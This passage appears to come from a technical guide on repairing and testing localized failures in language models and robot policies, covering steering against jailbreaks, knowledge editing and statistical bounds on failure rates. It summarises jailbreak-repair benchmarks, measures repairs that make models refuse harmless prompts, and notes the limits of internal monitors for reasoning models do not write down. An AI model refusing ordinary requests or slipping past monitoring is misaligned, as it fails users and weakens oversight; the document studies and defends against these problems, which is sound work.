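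Safety behaviour that depends on a few attention heads is fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) spread it over more heads by randomly switching heads off during training.

### Options for a distributed cause

When several components share a failure, a developer can change them directly, override their combined effect or retrain the model. Each approach makes different demands:

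| Repair | What it requires | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit several layers together | A precise target output for each failure | The old behaviour may return by another route |
| Scale down a group of heads | Heads that actively cause the error | Loses whatever else the heads do, and needs modified software |
| Steering | One direction that corrects most failures | The model needs the correction in every run |
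| Copy weights from a working version | A matching model without the fault | An exact search can take days, and components may work only together |
| Retrain on selected failures | Examples of the right behaviour | Some loss of general ability, and the circuit may move |
| Retrain more broadly | Much more data and computing time | Usually a larger loss of general ability |

When a failure has a distributed cause, its structure is a better guide to where to edit than the pattern of tracing scores. The results of Hase and colleagues give no reason to expect that copying that pattern across several layers will produce the best edit. If the contributions are additive, a strong change at one point may outweigh them all, and the developer can choose the point where the change does least harm. For an AND gate with several faulty inputs, the repair has to restore them together or supply their combined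 result later in the network. Scaling heads down helps only when they push the output towards the error, and it cannot supply a missing signal.

Steering adds a correction where the components' effects have already combined, so it doesn't require changing each component. But a fixed vector makes the same correction on every prompt, so it suits failures that share a cause. Sun and colleagues obtained a strong enough vector for only some of the tasks they considered, even for instructions with a clear format. In *Fragile Reasoning*, steering left most failures uncorrected.

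Retraining is the safer choice when the cause varies between prompts, since it does not require one location or one direction to fit every case. It is also the repair most likely to make an earlier map of the failure out of date. A developer who wants to restrict the training can start with MLP blocks for a factual error, but a faulty skill may require training more of the model.

Whatever the method, patching scores are best treated as a list of candidate locations for repair. The developer can try the same repair, tuned with equal effort, at the highest-ranked components, in neighbouring layers and at an equal number of randomly chosen components. If the repair works as well at the random components as at the highest-ranked ones, the scores have not helped, and the developer can choose a location based on the resources each repair requires and how well it lasts.

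## Testing a local repair before relying on it

Rerunning the prompts that exposed a failure is the easiest way to test a repair, but also the least informative. A repair can correct the model's responses to all of them and still fail when the same request is reworded, or it can correct them by making the model refuse anything similar. The developer's next round of training can also undo the repair. The tests below check for these problems, roughly in order of effort.

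| Test | What to run | Result that counts against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | The failing prompts the developer started with | The failure persists |
| Unseen variants | Paraphrases, translations, misspellings and new examples | The failure returns when the wording changes |
| Nearby inputs | Prompts that resemble the failing ones but already had correct answers | Correct answers change |
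| General ability | Standard benchmarks and samples of ordinary use | Scores fall |
| Other routes | New formats, longer conversations and a fresh search for responsible components | The failure returns through parts the repair left alone |
| Further training | All of the above, after a typical update | The repair fades, or its side effects grow |

After the first test, the developer should test on prompts they did not use to locate the failure or tune the repair. They should also run the unrepaired model on every test, since it may already handle many of the variants correctly.

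### Harmful variants and harmless neighbours

*PatchBench* covers the first four tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to give harmful help it should refuse. The researchers ran 15,314 prompts from public collections through eight open models. The classifier WildGuard flagged 6,380 responses as apparently giving such help. A language model ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 confirmed failures. Confirming the failures matters because a repair has nothing to correct if the model already refuses the prompt. Of the 309 distinct prompts, 241 appear for only one model, so a list of one model's failures is a poor guide to another's.

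For each failure, a language model writes 29 neighbours:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar;
- five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original;
- five harmless prompts that reuse its most harmful words, for example in a factual question.

The correction score is the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses. The preservation score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

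All four repairs in the study are steering methods. The simplest, AST, adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt:

h′ = h + αr

Here r is a direction associated with refusal and α is the strength. CAST adds this vector only when the activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strengths of two vectors for each prompt. AlphaSteer computes its vector from the prompt's own activations, in a way designed to leave harmless prompts almost unchanged. Each cell gives the correction score followed by the preservation score, in percent:

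| Model | No repair | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
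| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

Correction scores alone overstate how well AST works on the four smaller models. Its scores are the highest, but partly because it refuses harmless requests, including more than 70% of those put to Gemma. On Llama 3.1, AST and AdaSteer have almost the same correction score, but AST refuses about half of the harmless neighbours and AdaSteer about a third.

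The ranking also changes from model to model. AlphaSteer comes close to a selective repair on Qwen but makes both Llama models refuse a quarter of the harmless neighbours. AST does the most collateral damage on the smaller models and very little on Llama 4 Scout, where it also corrects less. A developer therefore has to test the repair on the model it is meant for.

Scoring harmless prompts that share a harmful prompt's structure separately from those that share its words can show what a repair responds to. On Llama 3.1, AlphaSteer mostly refused the harmless prompts with shared structure, while on Gemma, CAST was more likely to refuse those with shared words.

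Small differences in these scores mean little, because some scores moved by about ten percentage points when the researchers generated the neighbours with a different language model. WildGuard also missed 11 of the 78 refusals that human annotators had identified in a check of 202 responses, so some of the apparent failures were probably refusals. The preservation score counts any response other than a refusal as a success, even an incoherent one.

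The researchers tuned the repairs on separate prompts of the same types as the test prompts, so failures on other types of prompt could be harder to correct. Because steering does not require locating the components behind a failure, the results cannot show whether better localisation would make a repair more precise.

### What a general benchmark misses

Developers often check for side effects with a broad benchmark such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *PatchBench* shows how poorly this can reflect damage close to the repair. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the unrepaired model:

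| Repair | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 3.1 8B | −26.3 | −0.07 |
| CAST, Gemma 3 4B | −22.0 | −0.52 |
| AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | −23.3 | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer, Qwen2.5 3B | −14.2 | −2.50 |
| AlphaSteer, Gemma 3 4B | −4.0 | −10.20 |
| AdaSteer, Mistral 7B | −3.2 | −11.85 |

Applying CAST to Llama 3.1 hardly changed its MMLU accuracy, but the model began refusing more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Few MMLU questions look like jailbreaks, so most would not trigger the correction.

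The last two rows show the opposite problem. The models still answered almost all the harmless neighbours, but their MMLU accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points. A developer who tested only the neighbours would have approved a repair that did serious damage elsewhere. MMLU covers a narrow range of abilities, so the general test should also include the tasks people use the model for.

### Whether an edited fact reaches its consequences

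Editing one fact should also change some related answers. If a developer updates the team an athlete plays for, the model should also give the new team's league and stadium, but the athlete's nationality should stay the same. Researchers call these related changes ripple effects.

The usual tests of an edited fact do not check whether the model reasons from it. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) uses the example of changing the developer of the Chrome browser from Google to Apple. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, generalisation measures whether it does so when the question is paraphrased, and specificity measures whether other facts stay the same. A model could pass all three tests and still reason as if Google made Chrome.

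RippleEdits, a benchmark for ripple effects, adds questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested ten editing methods on its 839 edits to popular subjects. These are some of the scores for LLaMA3-8B, in percent:

| Method | New fact | Subject under another name | Logical consequences | Reasoning with the new fact | Subject's other facts kept | Other valid answers kept |
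|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022) | 96.3 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 99.2 | 62.6 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE (2025) | 99.1 | 66.4 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| SUIT (2025) | 98.7 | 68.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 58.2 | 47.6 |
| JNO (2026) | 96.2 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

The last column covers questions with several right answers, such as the names of a person's siblings, where adding one answer should not erase the others. All the methods taught the model the new fact almost every time, but those from 2025 got at most half of the reasoning questions right. Even these scores may be too high, because Huang and colleagues gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one. The scores therefore do not measure how far a single edit spreads on its own.

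Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, plans the changes to the main fact and its related facts together. It penalises large changes more heavily when the representation of an edited fact resembles that of a fact the model should keep. It also skips an edit when the planned changes do not produce the intended answers well enough, which happened for 3.7% of requests. Without this check, the model learned more of the new facts (98.9%) but scored 5 to 7 points lower on every other measure.

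Tests that remove parts of JNO show that a developer who checks only the corrected answer can miss large drops in other scores. Without the penalty on large changes, success on the new fact fell by only 1.4 points, while the two scores for keeping other facts fell by 16.3 and 19.2. Without the part that coordinates related facts, success on the new fact fell by 1.2 points, while the three scores for consequences fell by about 11 each.

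### Repairing a policy that acts

When a model controls a robot, each action affects the input it receives next, so a small error early in a task can lead to failure much later. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method requires knowing when each failed attempt began to go wrong, because the policy may have behaved well until then.

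They divided each attempt into chunks of 50 actions and gave GPT-5.5 the instruction, the outcome and a sequence of camera frames. It marked the earliest chunk with a visible mistake that would probably cause the failure. On 200 simulated failures, it chose the same chunk as a human annotator 56% of the time and came within one chunk 80% of the time. Using human labels instead raised the repaired policy's success rate only from 60.5% to 61.0%. It would be harder to tell when an error occurred if it wasn't visible in the images.

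The repair acts on the policy's hidden state h, just before the layer that outputs the movements. Eight small networks can each propose a correction Δhₖ, and a router either selects one of them or leaves the state alone:

h′ = h or h′ = h + Δhₖ

The policy's original weights stay fixed. To protect behaviour that already works, training minimises the following quantity on reliable states, which include the part of each failed attempt before the first mistake:

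L = mean of [−log p₀ + Σ pₖ‖Δhₖ‖²]

Here p₀ is the probability that the router assigns to leaving the state alone, and pₖ is the probability of correction k. The first term rewards the router for not intervening, and the second keeps unnecessary corrections small. After the first mistake, training favours corrections that move the state towards similar states from successful attempts, with a penalty on their size. The networks learn which movements are correct from successful demonstrations, since a failed attempt does not show what the robot should have done.

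Yu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, with the same 100 starting conditions per task for every method. The last column adds unfamiliar backgrounds, clutter and lighting:

| Training | Uses the policy's own attempts | Trained parameters | Success | Success in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.5% | 28.0% |
| Adapters across the model (LoRA) | No | 50 million | 50.5% | 24.8% |
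| Whole model | No | 3,353 million | 52.8% | 32.8% |
| Same correction networks, demonstrations only | No | 17 million | 49.3% | 30.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Yes | 694 million | 55.8% | – |
| FailPatch | Yes | 17 million | 60.5% | 37.5% |

On three tasks with a real robot, success rose from 41.1% to 57.8% over 90 trials per method, compared with 45.6% for LoRA.

The improvement over the original policy is unlikely to be due to chance (two-proportion test, p ≈ 0.002 in simulation and p ≈ 0.025 on the real robot). The lead over reinforcement learning is less certain (p ≈ 0.17), although reinforcement learning took nearly seven times as long. Each of the trained alternatives to reinforcement learning appears to have been run only once, so variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

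These success rates are averages, which can rise even if the repair breaks some attempts that used to succeed. A gain of 11 points could come from fixing 11 of every 100 attempts and breaking none, or from fixing 30 and breaking 19. Every method was tested from the same starting conditions, so it would be easy to count fixed and broken attempts separately. The original policy had also learned 46 other tasks, which these success rates do not cover. The repair made the policy more reliable on the repaired tasks, but about 40% of attempts still failed.

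### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a repaired model still fails on a share p of prompts. The chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the failure does not recur in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 0.99%. It could therefore still occur in about one of every 100 prompts, which could mean thousands of failures a day in a widely used product. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a recurrence. If the failure recurs once in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

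Trials without failures are weak evidence that a repair worked if the failure was already rare. An unrepaired model that fails on 0.5% of prompts has a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test.

The formula assumes that each trial gives independent information, which paraphrases of the same prompt do not. If a repair works on one version, it will probably work on the others. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

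n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 clean trials consist of 15 failures in 20 versions each, the bound depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between versions | Effective trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

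The developer cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They can estimate it from the unrepaired model or an earlier version of the repair, or cautiously count each original failure once. For each model, *PatchBench* has 1,000 harmful prompts based on 50 original failures. If a repaired model refused all 1,000, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3% treating the prompts as independent, but 5.8% counting each original failure once.

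Passing a test is weaker evidence that a repair works if the developer has tried many repairs. A repair with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 independent trials. If a developer tests 20 such repairs and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The developer should therefore test the chosen repair on a final set of prompts not used for any earlier version.

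The bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as those in the test. People trying to jailbreak a model look for prompts that work, so they may succeed far more often than a random sample suggests.

### The same repair in other places

A repair can pass every test even though its location made no difference, as the edits to random components in the previous section showed. The developer should therefore run the same tests on repairs of the same size to random components, and on a model trained without restricting the changes to any location.

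For a fair comparison, the random sets need the same number and mix of components as the located set, and each repair needs the same training data, number of adjustable weights and amount of tuning. If location did not matter, the repair to the located set would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating the repairs to 19 random sets, which corresponds to p = 0.05.

Developers should compare the side effects of repairs only when the repairs correct the failure equally often. Otherwise, a weak repair may look precise because it changes little. AST and AdaSteer can be usefully compared on Llama 3.1 because their correction scores are almost equal. CAST's high preservation score on Llama 4 Scout, however, is partly due to its low correction score of 44.6%.

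Unrestricted training should likewise use the same examples as the local repair and continue until it corrects the failure equally often. The comparison in *FailPatch* only partly meets this standard. Training the whole model was less effective than the local repair, but it used only successful demonstrations. The local repair also learned from the policy's own attempts, so the difference could come from the data.

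Yu and colleagues tried other designs at the same location. A single correction network with as many parameters as the eight together achieved 55.8%, and removing the option to leave the state alone gave 56.5%. They chose the location because a simple classifier could tell reliable states from failing ones better there than in the visual features or the predicted movements. That supports the choice, but a repair of the same size in another layer would test it more directly.

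### Other routes and later updates

Paraphrases and misspellings mostly test whether a repair depends on the exact wording. The failure may also arise through another path in the network, which a different kind of task could expose. If the original prompts were direct questions, the developer can turn them into multiple-choice questions, place them late in a long conversation, or make the answer one step in a larger task.

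The developer can use any prompts that still fail to run a new patching search on the repaired model. If the search finds the original components again, the repair may have been too weak. If it finds others, they may provide a second route to the failure or may have begun to compensate for the repaired components. The developer should repeat the search on several samples, since a single search can be unstable. If the repair uses steering, the failure can also return simply because a copy of the model runs without the added vector.

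Further training can undo a repair even if it passed every earlier test. Retraining on a few related facts has restored knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten, and fine-tuning can change which components matter. Later repairs can also cause problems. When Huang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in sequence, using questions from the ZsRE dataset, the score for giving the new answers was 94.0% with AlphaEdit but only 1.9% with ROME. A method that works for one correction may therefore fail when a model needs regular corrections.

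To test whether the repair survives further training, the developer can give one copy of the repaired model a typical update and train another on a few examples related to the failure, then repeat the other tests on both. The unrepaired model should go through the same training, because an update alone may make the failure more or less common. Steering vectors need particular attention because the update may change the activations they were computed from.

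Tools that read a model's internal activity could help to detect a recurrence of the failure that its outputs do not reveal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from outputs alone. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough as a primary line of defence. This assessment concerns monitoring tools, not activation patching, but the same caution applies to a repair. Even if an internal monitor detects no problem, the developer still needs to test what the model does.
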